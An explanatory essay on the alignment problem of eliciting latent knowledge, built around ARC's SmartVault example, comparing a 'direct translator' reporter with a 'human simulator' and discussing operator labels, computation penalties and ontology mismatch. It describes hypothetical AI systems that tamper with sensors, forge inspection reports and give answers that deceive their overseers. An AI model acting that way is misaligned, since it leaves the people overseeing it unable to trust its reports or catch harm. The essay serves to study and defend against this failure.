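# Training an AI's reporter on a human-operated SmartVault, and why ontology mismatch defeats it

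## The SmartVault and the two ways a reporter can answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A trained model may represent facts about the world that its users cannot observe. The problem is to find a way to train the model to report those facts truthfully when asked. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). When ARC announced the report, it said the core difficulty was learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

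"Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. The 2021 text never states this outright, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) does. Knowledge can be latent in this sense even when the human and the AI receive the same data. In the paper's example, a drone streams its camera and laser scanner data to a human operator. The operator can't interpret the laser readings, but the AI can work out from them how large and how far away things are.

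### A vault, a camera and a search

Christiano and colleagues imagine a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators (devices that act on the room). The owners can watch the diamond through a camera, but they cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so they build an AI to do it.

The core of this AI is the predictor, a model trained to take the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predict the video the camera will record if the SmartVault carries out those actions. A search runs many action sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted video scores highest. The scores come from a second model, which the developers train on human judgements of how good such videos look. Because people only have to recognise a good outcome on screen, without understanding the actions that led to it,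 the system can find defences that no person would have thought of.

The score depends only on the video. Suppose one plan stops the thief, and another lets the thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it. In the example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. If the two videos look the same, the two plans get the same score. Where real protection is difficult and faking it is easy, the search may well find the fake, even if nothing in the system has deception as a goal. The fake may even score higher. Christiano's *My research methodology*, an earlier post that uses much the same set-up, notes that a fabricated scene can look better than any future the AI could bring about.

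More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them but don't want to depend on them. A complicated enough plan might defeat every sensor at once, and even a person who goes in to look, if the system can overpower the inspector and forge the inspection report. They also think it would be bad to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system.

To forecast correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the thief has left with it, the predictor must somehow represent whatever makes the camera show that. This information is missing from the video, so the developers' alternative is to add a second output to the network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers "no" whenever the diamond has gone, the owners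 can reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

### Two networks of variables

What a reporter could do with the predictor's computation depends on what that computation looks like, and nobody can describe in advance how a future neural network will work inside. Christiano and colleagues therefore pick a simple possibility and reason about that. They suppose that the predictor makes its forecasts with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows between them, where an arrow means that one variable depends on another. Each variable has a probability distribution given the values of its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it. Together these fix the probability of any complete state of affairs:

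P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Some variables might be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room, and others as fine as the voltage on one wire. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions to their known values, computes the probability distribution of all the other variables given those values, and reads off the second part of the video. If it forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere in that distribution.

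The humans who label the training data are also modeled as using a Bayes net, but a different one. They watch both parts of the video, read the action sequence, infer the values of the variables in their own net, and use the relevant variables to answer a question.

The authors grant that neither people nor neural networks really think like this. But they want a training method that works however the predictor works inside. A predictor that reasons with a Bayes net is logically and physically possible, so the method has to work for that one too. They also expect a real, messy system to do something resembling such inference among much else, and they see no reason why the mess would make honest reporting easier to train. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announces a contest for new ideas, describes the Bayes net as just one test case. In another, the AI makes deductions from premises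 that a neural network generates.

According to a footnote, the messiness of realistic models could delay failure, so a method that breaks in a Bayes net with a billion parameters might work in a realistic model until it reaches a trillion. The Bayes net simplification is therefore fair for showing that a method can fail, but not for estimating how often or how soon.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

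Suppose the predictor has a variable for each position (x, y, z) in space, and the variable's value is whatever occupies that position. The humans have one variable for the diamond's location, which can be "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country".

The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator. It starts from the values the predictor has already worked out for its own variables. It goes through the positions until it finds the diamond's, checks which of the three human categories those coordinates fall under, and sets the human variable to match. It does the same, with other functions, for any other human variables the question involves. Then it answers from those variables as a human would.

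The human simulator takes much less from the predictor: the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part. It runs the humans' inference procedure on these to work out what a person would conclude from seeing the video and the actions, then answers as that person would.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a glass copy without leaving any trace on the video. Both reporters use the same predictor, whose variables correctly place the diamond at coordinates inside the robber's pack. The direct translator fills in the human variables with what people ought to believe, so it answers "in a robber's pack". The human simulator fills them in with what people would believe after watching the video, so it answers "in the vault".

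Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no general recipe for the translating functions, and no proof that such functions always exist. Their intuition is that both networks predict well because both correspond to reality, so a translation could run from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to the human ones. They do construct one case where the translation is fully explicit, using the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. In their version the predictor holds a probability distribution over entire histories of the grid. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that drift about or flicker. Somebody asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. Writing w for a history of the grid, the two reporters compute:

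- Direct translator: the sum, over all w, of P_AI(w) × (1 if the object's cell pattern is at that place and time in w, otherwise 0)
- Human simulator: the sum, over all w, of P_AI(w) × P_human(the object is there, given the cell counts that w would produce)

Each is a definite program that someone could write down. They come apart wherever the cell counts would mislead a human.

### The weak-AI baseline and why it fails

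The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only questions that people can answer correctly. In Christiano and colleagues' baseline version, a weak AI operates the SmartVault. Its plans are simple enough for humans to follow everything from the video and the actions, and any interference with a sensor is blatant. Humans label these cases, and the developers train the reporter on the labels, hoping it will keep answering truthfully once a stronger AI takes over with plans that no human can follow.

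Christiano had described the recipe before, in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, and reported that many of the optimists he had met among machine-learning researchers were counting on some strategy that would get smart models to generalise this way. The hope has some basis. The predictor has already done the hard part, which is working out what is going on, and putting the result into human terms looks like the natural way to answer.

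Training adjusts the reporter to lower its loss, which measures the mismatch between its answers and the labels. Each label records what a human concluded from the video and the actions. The human simulator computes that conclusion, so it matches every label. The direct translator computes what really happened, as far as the predictor represents it. In the baseline's easy cases the humans are right about what happened, so the direct translator also matches every label, and the loss does not distinguish the two reporters.

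| Case | Diamond there? | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI locks the door and the thief gives up | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Weak AI leaves the door open and the thief takes the diamond on camera | No | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Strong AI's plan allows an invisible swap | No | None: outside the training data | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give the same answers on all the training data, so they have the same loss. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network step by step to reduce the loss, therefore has no basis in the data for favouring either one. Even a single labelling mistake would favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake, while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside. They see several plausible ways to reduce the error rate, such as penalising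 only answers that a human is confident are wrong, and they regard the equal loss that remains with perfect labels as the deeper obstacle.

Any finite set of data fits countless absurd rules. For example, a reporter could answer correctly in every year except 2022 and say "banana" throughout that one. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets such counterexamples aside, on the expectation that ordinary techniques for discouraging needlessly odd solutions will deal with them. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it follows one coherent rule, which is in a sense the literal description of how the labels were made.

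If training produces the human simulator, the owners still have their original problem, because the reporter will approve any plan whose video would convince a human, and the search is good at finding such plans. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says it is not obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent would find. It doesn't show that training will produce the human simulator, but it counts that possibility as a defeat for the baseline.

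### The builder and the breaker

That verdict follows from the rules of a game that ARC uses for its research. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker responds with a test case, which is a concrete way the predictor and the humans might reason. The builder then describes the reporter that training should produce, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can respond by pressing for details until they expose an inconsistency in the breaker's story, or by arguing that training would favour the good reporter. If either works, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. In the round above, the builder proposed the weak-AI baseline, and the breaker won with two mismatched Bayes nets as the test case and the human simulator as the bad reporter.

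Such defences sometimes succeed. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a failure story in which an AI simulates the physical world in low-level detail. The story was inconsistent because the simulation would have to include the AI's own computer. He found that the basic problem remained in a less extreme version of the story, but the breaker had to do the extra work of finding that version.

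One plausible failure is enough to reject a strategy, even if that failure is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues use this worst-case standard because they worry that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another. The standard also speeds up their research, since they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. A strategy must also be competitive, meaning that it needs only a little more computation than training the same AI without it. Otherwise somebody would be tempted to skip it. Christiano put the chance that any solution to ELK meets the worst-case standard at perhaps 50%. A strategy that fails the standard might still work well on the systems people actually build.

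The breaker must also meet three conditions for a wrong answer to count as a counterexample. First, the model must understand the question, and it does if it can predict how humans would answer many kinds of hypothetical questions about what the words mean. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong. Reporting that the diamond is still there qualifies if someone has stolen it and left a fake, but the case is too borderline if its carbon atoms have been replaced one at a time over many years. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge and leave this to human judgement, but they consider it a telling sign when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while reporting that the event did not happen. The glass copy meets all three conditions. The predictor forecasts a diamond on screen *because* a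 convincing fake will be there, yet the human simulator reports that the diamond is in the vault.

Every label in the baseline came from someone who judged by the video and the actions, so the human simulator can match the labels by reproducing those judgments. Labels from someone who knew the truth by another route, in cases that would fool a viewer, should count against the human simulator. A trusted person operating the SmartVault could supply such labels, and this is the first repair that Christiano and colleagues try. ARC suspected that better data, even with every label correct, would never be enough to separate the two reporters without a term in the loss that depends on the model's internal structure.

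## Training on cases a human operated, and the wrong reporter that still fits them

In this version of the training, a person chooses the SmartVault's actions instead of the weak AI. She tries to fool other people, who see only the video and the list of actions. She then answers the questions about what happened, instead of the people watching, and the developers train the reporter to match her answers. If she froze the camera's picture and carried the diamond out, she answers that the diamond is gone, although everyone watching would have said it was still there.

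The developers have to trust the operator, because nobody else can vouch for her labels, but she doesn't have to be cleverer or better informed than the observers. Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that all the humans reason with the same Bayes net, so any advantage the operator has over an observer must come from being at the controls. Where people know different things, the developers can collect labels from many of them, each labeling the cases they understand, and "the human net" then stands loosely for their pooled knowledge.

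### Why the operator knows more than the observer

The operator watches the first part of the video, looks for an idea that would let her tamper with the camera, and picks actions to carry it out. The observer has to infer her idea from the actions and the video. So the operator ends up with unusually confident and accurate values for the few variables in her net that her plan depended on, though she may know no more than the observer about everything else.

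Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the camera's software. Suppose it has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of if she went looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan around number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. He would have understood number 9, but it didn't occur to him.

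An observer might usually have to consider exponentially many ideas rather than a hundred, and then even great care won't close the gap. For example, the operator could write some text and encrypt it. An observer with exactly her abilities would need an exponentially long time to work out what she had written.

The human simulator that defeated the baseline copies the observer's conclusion, so for vulnerability 9 it reports no tampering, which the label now contradicts. The direct translator reads its answer from the predictor's variables, so it matches the label if those variables represent the exploit. Sometimes the operator will find a trick that also fools the predictor, and then the direct translator gets the label wrong too. The builder accepts this because the aim is only to avoid penalizing the direct translator undeservedly. Unlike the baseline's labels, these labels favor the direct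 translator over a simulator of the observer during gradient descent.

### A reporter that checks all hundred vulnerabilities

Labels can rule out only the reporters that get some of them wrong, and the direct translator has rivals besides the observer's simulator. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a language model whose trainers mark its answers right or wrong. The model learns not to say that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and to say that sticking a fork in an electrical socket gives you a shock. Those marks fit the rule "tell the truth", but they may fit the rule "give the top-voted answer on Quora" equally well. For the operated SmartVault, the breaker needs a rule that matches the operator's answers as well as telling the truth does.

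Christiano and colleagues find a wrong reporter that still fits these cases by noticing where the operator's plan came from. She knew something the observer didn't, but she devised the plan using the same human net he uses, so he could follow it if she explained it. A person who had considered everything a human can consider would therefore have caught her.

One possible reporter performs perfect inference in the human net. Given the video and the actions, it computes the true joint probability distribution over all the human variables. This would be like simulating an observer who systematically checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. When he gets to number 9, he sees that the actions exploit it, so the reporter answers "tampering", which matches the label.

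Perfect inference in a net that size would take far too much computation, so the breaker instead uses a reporter that does the best inference it can, called the best-effort human simulator. This reporter will miss some of the operator's tricks, and the question is whether the direct translator catches any that it misses.

Suppose the predictor has identified the exploit. A human could devise this exploit, so the human net can represent it, and the best-effort simulator will identify it too if it reasons hard enough in that net. Both reporters then match the label. If the predictor has missed the exploit, the direct translator has nothing to translate and answers wrongly, and the best-effort simulator does no worse. So no case in the training data gives the direct translator an advantage.

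In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues put part of this more strongly, arguing that if the predictor correctly forecast an innocent-looking video, it must have identified the vulnerability. That doesn't seem to follow, because a predictor that overlooked the exploit would also forecast an ordinary video, which is what a good fake looks like. The counterexample still holds, because both reporters are wrong when the predictor overlooks the exploit. It depends much more on the assumption that the best-effort simulator can find, within human concepts, whatever human trick the predictor found. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge subtleties here, and a builder can challenge the assumption by making that inference require a lot of computation.

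The better labels achieve little, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. The operator runs 1,000 cases and tampers with the camera in 400 of them. The observer misses 300 of the 400, and the predictor misses 10 of those 300. Neither the observer nor the predictor raises a false alarm, and the operator labels every case correctly. Later, a strong AI finds 100 attacks that are outside human knowledge but the predictor represents correctly.

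| Reporter (illustrative figures) | Wrong answers on 1,000 operated cases | Attacks reported, out of 100 outside human knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator of the observer | 300 | 0 |
| Direct translator | 10 | 100 |
| Best-effort human simulator | 10 | 0 |

The operator's labels count heavily against the observer's simulator, but the other two reporters fit them equally well. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. With a million operated cases in the same proportions, each of those two would make the same 10,000 mistakes.

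### An attack that no operator could plan

Christiano and colleagues suggest an attack of the kind in the last column that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's working memory under conditions that look harmless to a human. The attack relies on physical principles that humans don't understand, and the human net has no variable for them. A reporter can check all hundred vulnerabilities, find none of them in use, and correctly conclude that, as far as the human net goes, nothing happened.

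The predictor represents the attack, because it has to model the corrupted memory to forecast the video. The direct translator only has to report that the picture on the screen no longer comes from the room. Humans have a concept for that, so the translator doesn't need to explain the transistors.

No operator could have put such a case in the training data, because she could not have planned it. The owners may not discover it afterwards either. ARC says a proposal must handle the possibility that no further action will reveal the tampering, for instance because the attack has replaced the camera's view of the world with a convincing simulation. It must also handle the possibility that undetectable attacks don't resemble detectable ones in any way a human could recognise. In that case, a reporter couldn't extend what it learned from the operator's tricks just by looking for similar ones.

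The best-effort simulator is still a much better reporter than the one it replaces. If a SmartVault AI could only use tricks that humans could also devise, the simulator would catch as many of them as the direct translator. A commenter under ARC's announcement similarly suggested that strategies like this one look more workable if the AI stays below the level of the smartest possible human. But the owners built the search to find plans that no person would have thought of, and the two reporters give different answers about those plans.

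A reporter that learned to predict the operator's answers would probably still say the diamond was in the vault after the transistor attack, even though the operator who supplied the labels knew what she was doing. In Christiano and colleagues' analysis, the reporter would have to simulate a human operator who issued that sequence of actions. She would probably have chanced on it with no idea that it did anything, and she would be as surprised by the truth as the observer.

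"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes that an accident isn't the most likely explanation. An attack this precise almost never happens by luck, so a careful reasoner would look for another explanation. A trained model could still very plausibly fall back on the accident, since nothing in its training was so improbable. The better explanation may be something worse, perhaps that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is now choosing the actions. A reporter that predicts the operator's labels would then presumably predict whatever labels that AI chose to enter.

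### When the operator is wrong

The operator is better placed to know what happened, but her labels still record only what she believes, so her mistakes favour a simulator just as labelling mistakes did in the baseline. Suppose she thinks she has frozen the camera's picture, but the software has restored the live feed without her noticing. She labels the case as tampering, and the direct translator is penalised for answering "no tampering". If she makes 20 such mistakes in the invented example, the direct translator's count rises from 10 to 30, while the count for a reporter that copies her mistakes stays at 10.

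The damage comes from systematic errors, the kind a model can learn to predict. A random slip of the finger costs every reporter the same. In their appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues say that the direct translator can in some sense tolerate no systematic error at all. With a billion labels, that would mean an error rate below one in a billion. They suggest several ways to get closer:

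- An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, so that the human withholds judgement in doubtful cases. It doesn't matter if this happens often, provided that enough confident labels remain.
- A reporter that needs fewer labels can tolerate a higher error rate. If 10,000 are enough, any rate well below 1 in 10,000 will do. The method for learning from fewer labels must not itself favour the human simulator, however, and letting the reporter share the predictor's parameters might do just that.
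- If a handful of labels decide which reporter the training produces, the developers may be able to find them by measuring each label's influence on the answers in confusing cases. They could then check those labels again or throw them out.

When a human operates the SmartVault, a more intricate plan is more likely to expose a reporter that simulates the observer, but the operator is also more likely to have misjudged what her plan did.

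Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the same problem earlier, expected such errors to be a central difficulty for sufficiently powerful AI. Christiano and colleagues prefer to deal with them later. They argue that a training method that favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect would still favour it when a few are wrong, and that no one can measure how many wrong labels the method tolerates until it exists.

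### A ladder of ever stronger evaluators

If one clever operator can rule out a reporter that simulates the observer, a long series of evaluators might rule out simulation altogether. A commenter under ARC's prize announcement proposed starting with a weak evaluator, H₁, who is easy to fool. If the reporter learns to simulate H₁, the developers punish it severely and move on to a slightly stronger H₂, and so on up to H₁₀₀, who has full human ability. The commenter hoped the reporter would eventually generalise to never deceiving anyone.

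A reply in the thread offered a different generalisation, in which the reporter answers as H₁₀₀ would. That rule also gets a perfect score at every step, because the developers have no evaluator beyond H₁₀₀ to contradict it. The commenter objected that a reporter trained only on H₁ to H₁₀ has had no chance to learn how H₁₀₀ thinks.

The commenter illustrated the objection with a scheme in which each case has a label from H₁, which the reporter sees, and a label from H₁₀₀, which it doesn't. About a tenth of the H₁ labels are deliberately wrong. The reporter earns 1 point for agreeing with a correct H₁ label and 10 for correcting a wrong one, and it loses 1,000 for any other answer. This heavily penalizes repeating the weak evaluator's mistakes, but it still rewards only agreement with H₁₀₀. The commenter granted that a simulator of H₁₀₀ would earn a perfect score, but asked how the reporter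 could learn to simulate an evaluator whose labels it never sees.

One reply was that models often acquire abilities nobody showed them in training, and that the direct translator also depends on such an ability, since nobody can show the model how its variables correspond to human ones. On this view, training is like drawing programs at random and keeping the first with a perfect score. Under the worst-case rules, the builder has to show that this program could not be a simulator of H₁₀₀. Another reply was that the reporter could come to simulate H₁₀₀ gradually. A reporter that has learned to imitate H₂ fails against H₃, so it learns to look a few steps ahead, perhaps to H₅. When that fails against H₆, it may look ahead to H₁₀, and so on until it simulates H₁₀₀, the only form of imitation that never fails.

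The next idea was to make it hard for the reporter to predict whom to simulate. Each case would go to a random committee of 50 experts from a pool of 100, which allows about 10²⁹ committees, far too many to simulate one by one. The commenter admitted that this wasn't foolproof in the worst case, but hoped to prove that training would be exponentially unlikely to produce a simulator of all 100 experts. But such a simulator could ignore the committees and answer from everything the 100 experts collectively understand. Wherever human understanding is enough, its answer would match the direct translator's. Where a committee lacks the relevant expert and labels the case wrongly, both reporters would receive the same penalty.

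Hiding information from the reporter may not stop it from simulating a human. In another proposal by the same commenter, humans label each case using a sharp video while the reporter gets only a blurred one, so it can't show the simulated human what the real one saw. A reply pointed out that a predictor good enough to work out what happened from the blurred video may also be good enough to work out what a human with the sharp one would have concluded. Operated cases have the same problem, because the operator's private knowledge is also hidden from the reporter, and the best-effort simulator reconstructs it.

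None of this proves that the ladder would fail on a real system. One respondent, though somewhat sceptical, conceded that it might lead to honest answers in practice.

### Making the simulator pay for its inference

The best-effort simulator has to work for its matching labels. For every question it runs an inference through the human net, trying one vulnerability after another. The direct translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed. The developers could exploit this difference by charging the reporter for its computing time:

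total loss = labelling error + λ × reporter's computing time

Here λ is a positive number that the developers choose. The two reporters make the same number of errors on cases a human operated, so training favors the faster one. The direct translator is faster if looking up an answer takes less work than inferring it again.

Looking up an answer can take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor whose net has 10¹³ variables. Almost any question might then require the direct translator to consult a great many of them, which adds up even if it does very little with each. The computation needed for inference in the human net doesn't depend on the size of the predictor. If that amount were fixed, simulation would take less computation than direct translation once the predictor was large enough, and the penalty on computation would select the wrong reporter. But a best-effort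 simulator has to keep up with whatever the predictor can detect, so it may need more computation too, while the direct translator goes on reusing work the predictor has already done.

Which effect is stronger depends on how hard the training questions are, and the operator can set puzzles that take her no effort but would take anyone else an enormous amount. In the extreme case, she encrypts a message and the training question is what the message said. She already knows the answer, but the best-effort simulator would have to break the cipher.

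Unfortunately, the predictor would also have to decrypt the message. If it can't, none of its variables contains the message, so the direct translator has nothing to look up and loses its advantage over the simulator. A useful question has to be hard to answer by inference in the human net, yet the predictor must already have computed the answer and stored it in a form that takes little computation to read. There must also be no other shortcut that would save the simulator more time than translation does.

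Christiano and colleagues don't know whether such a set of questions exists, but they say this counterexample leaves much more hope than their earlier ones, and they leave the idea open for further research. In its contest rules, ARC assumes that a human questioner can't think of questions that would force the simulator into hard inference, but it doesn't rule out that the designer of a training algorithm might find a trick for generating them. If Christiano and colleagues had to train a reporter for a powerful AI at short notice, they would ask highly skilled people to devise the most demanding cases they could, without a general method for doing so.

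The penalty could be useful even if it didn't make honesty the winning policy. A simulator with limited time might use the predictor's variables to choose which of the hundred vulnerabilities to check first. It would still miss the transistor attack, but it would contain a working piece of the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues would be happy with this result, because they think the hardest part of the problem is finding any task for which direct translation is the best solution.

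## From gaps in human knowledge to ontology mismatch

The transistor attack defeats the operator because the human net has no variable for the physics behind it. The builder can respond by improving the net. People already improve their nets when they read, weigh arguments or run experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". An AI that learns very fast would outpace ordinary science, so the builder gives the humans AI assistants that speed up the work and explain the results. The operator then learns the physics, plans the transistor attack herself and labels it as tampering. A reporter that does its best inference in the old human net misses the attack and gets the label wrong.

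The assistants might themselves be misaligned. Several proposals, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, try to prevent this. Loosely, they all train AIs only on tasks that can be split repeatedly into subtasks until a human can check the smallest ones directly. Christiano and colleagues assume the best case for the builder, where the assistants do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly. Christiano had already spent some time looking for obstacles to such proposals, and thought the most severe were those that remain even in this case.

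### Knowledge that costs too much to explain

The breaker replies that there is no reason to expect gradient descent and science to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. Gradient descent arrived at the predictor's net because that net explained the training data well, whereas science extends the human net by steps that people understand. Either process might need less computation for a particular piece of knowledge.

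Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds the way it does could well cost far more to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. The best way to understand biology might then be to train large networks on biological data, and people might know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

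This matters because a solution has to be competitive. Ideally, its extra cost would grow more slowly than the cost of training the AI. The assistants therefore have a limited budget, which limits how good a human-understandable net they can reach. The wrong reporter does its best inference in the best net they reach. It answers every training question correctly as far as the operator and her assistants can tell, but it misses any attack that depends on knowledge missing from that net.

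The breaker has shown only that such a gap is plausible. A builder could rule it out with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, without needing much more computation. Christiano and colleagues don't know how that argument would go, or how to refute a breaker who answers "no" each time the builder asks whether humans could learn some fact by a given method.

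A commenter asked ARC whether the strategy would work with unlimited resources. ARC guessed that it wouldn't, though the counterexamples become messier. The humans would still have finite training data and no scheme for collecting it. Nobody has shown that human deliberation would work out all the science even with unlimited time, and goal-directed processes might arise within deliberation on that scale and take it over.

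Another commenter asked for any method that works, even one with major drawbacks. ARC suggested training the AI to predict what humans would predict instead of what will happen, which gives up most of the AI's usefulness. ARC knew of no method, however much computation it used, that would keep abilities far beyond human ones and still get honest answers. The competitiveness requirement lets the breaker construct a clear counterexample to AI-assisted science, but dropping the requirement wouldn't obviously let the builder succeed.

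### Searching for the best human net

If gradient descent is so good at finding useful models, humans could use it to find a better net for themselves. This is the idea behind imitative generalization. A search goes through possible changes to the human net. For each change, a trained model forecasts how a person with AI assistants would predict the video after adopting it. The search then looks for the change with the highest score:

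score = accuracy of the human's predictions after the change − penalty for changes the human finds improbable

The penalty keeps the result closer to what a human would have thought likely beforehand. If a theory of transistors improves the predictions, the search can find it without anyone discovering it in a laboratory. The operator adopts the best change the search finds, with help from her assistants because it may be too large for one person to understand. She then runs the SmartVault and labels the results.

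The whole search can use only as much computation as training the AI without any safety method. Christiano and colleagues call this approach even more speculative than AI-assisted science, but they again assume that the technical problems have solutions. If so, the operator can label attacks that a feasible amount of science would never have revealed to her, and the previous incorrect reporter's answers won't match those labels.

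However, the score rewards good predictions of the video. The builder hopes the search will add transistors to the net and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged, but in the worst case the net that predicts best has no variables for either. The operator could then forecast every frame without being able to tell whether the diamond is in the vault, and she could label only the observations themselves. Christiano and colleagues call this counterexample ontology mismatch.

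"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" adds in a footnote that the search might keep the old variables but change their meaning, which is as bad as replacing them, or worse if the human doesn't notice. Suppose the variable for "diamond in the vault" has come to mean that the camera will show a diamond. The variable would be very useful for predicting the video, but an operator who trusted it would label every convincing fake as safe. Training would then penalise the direct translator for answering correctly.

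Christiano and colleagues want a method for the pessimistic case, in which AI systems quickly build broad, incomprehensible and extremely useful models, and somebody has an economic incentive to use them. They therefore set aside the hope that people could use gradient descent only for narrow subjects such as transistors and keep their own broad picture of the world.

Humans may still be able to understand the new net by studying it, even if they could never have discovered it themselves. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, along with a program that turns it into video. Working out the rules by science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the running code we might match its parts to everyday things in a few years. The right match might be obvious once we found it.

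The authors don't want to rely on that hope. They want a procedure for recognising the right match in any net the breaker proposes, which a team of humans could carry out with enough time, even if nobody ever runs it. Without such a procedure, the builder still has the original problem. The humans have a net that predicts very well and want to ask it about diamonds, but if they train a reporter only on the answers they are sure of, they may get a human simulator.

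### The problem of matching concepts

Ontology identification is the task of finding the right match between an AI's probabilistic model and the human one, when the two do correspond in some way. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on this problem for years, and Christiano and colleagues credit them. They often studied what an AI should do with its goals when its picture of the world changes, or how to judge strange borderline cases. The 2021 version of the problem requires only correct answers to plain questions, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera.

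A simple question may seem to have no right answer when an AI's concepts are very different from a person's. Christiano and colleagues consider an AI that models the world as constantly changing fields, and a person who asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI may have no variable for a chair that persists over time. But in the human picture, the chair at 7:06 looks like the one at 7:05 because it is the same chair, so the AI should still answer "yes". If someone had swapped the chair for a lookalike, by however strange a technique, that explanation would be false, and "yes, nothing has happened to it" would be plainly wrong.

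The test gives less guidance when the human concept is mistaken. Suppose people blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, and ask an AI that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party. Christiano and colleagues would not accept that case as a counterexample, because the human theory is not detailed enough to make any answer clearly wrong.

They discuss three kinds of mismatch:

- **Lower-level concepts.** Humans think of solid bodies and fluids, and the AI thinks of atoms. Or humans use the standard model of particle physics, and the AI uses vibrating strings. These make good simplified examples, but the authors don't think such a mismatch is very likely. If it did occur, science might well keep up with gradient descent by tracking how the new structures give rise to the old ones.
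- **Higher-level concepts.** The AI makes long-term forecasts from principles about memes and sociology that never mention any individual's beliefs or wishes. It should still be able to predict what individuals will say, which is all a human simulator needs.
- **Messy concepts.** The AI's way of thinking doesn't divide into levels at all. Its habits of reasoning might be tangled up with its beliefs about particular things, or it might work directly from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy.

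"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes messy ontology mismatch as by far the most worrying kind. It cites the large language models of the time, in which researchers could recognise some structures and computations but not many others. The report also calls it plausible that such models think mostly in human concepts, and argues only that nobody knew enough to be confident of it.

Besides reasoning in an unfamiliar net, a real predictor might, for example, train a small model of its own to simulate the objects it has noticed, and that inner model could have latent knowledge too. Christiano and colleagues tentatively treated this kind of learned optimisation as the other main difficulty of ELK. They were very unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, but they started with it because the other cases seemed to build on it.

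### Why a simpler reporter may be the wrong one

Ontology mismatch harms training on human-operated cases in two ways. It allows attacks like the transistor attack, which no operator could plan or label. It can also make direct translation so complicated that training selects the simulator when both fit the data.

The second problem matters because a preference for simple reporters looks like a natural way to break the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain the whole human net and a method of inference, while the direct translator needs only a record of how each human concept appears in the predictor, without all the relationships between the concepts. The developers could therefore penalise the reporter's complexity in the same way as its computing time.

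Christiano and colleagues measure complexity in their pseudocode as the sum of the reporter's squared parameters. They also suggest training a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as which locations contain diamonds. A translator for that question needs only a few concepts, while a simulator would still need most of the human net to answer it well.

The breaker replies by making the predictor larger. The simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends only on the human net, but the translator's may grow with every layer that separates the predictor's concepts from ours. To count the people in a room, the translator might have to find them among rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. The physical world has finite complexity, so this growth must eventually stop, but by then the simulator may be the simpler reporter.

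The Game of Life world makes the comparison more exact. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor tracks the cells. The humans get one cell count for each 1,000-by-1,000 block and explain these counts with a short catalogue of objects. Object A has four cells and stays still, D has five and moves diagonally, and E has thirteen and moves along the rows or columns. If someone asks where a D at (4, 10) at time 30 will be at time 34, a human can answer (5, 11) without knowing how its five cells are arranged.

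The direct translator does need that arrangement. It has to look for D among the cells, so it contains a dictionary that gives the exact pattern for each object. The human simulator contains the humans' rules for how objects behave. Christiano and colleagues assume that everything else in either reporter is simple, so which reporter is simpler depends on whether the dictionary is simpler than the rules.

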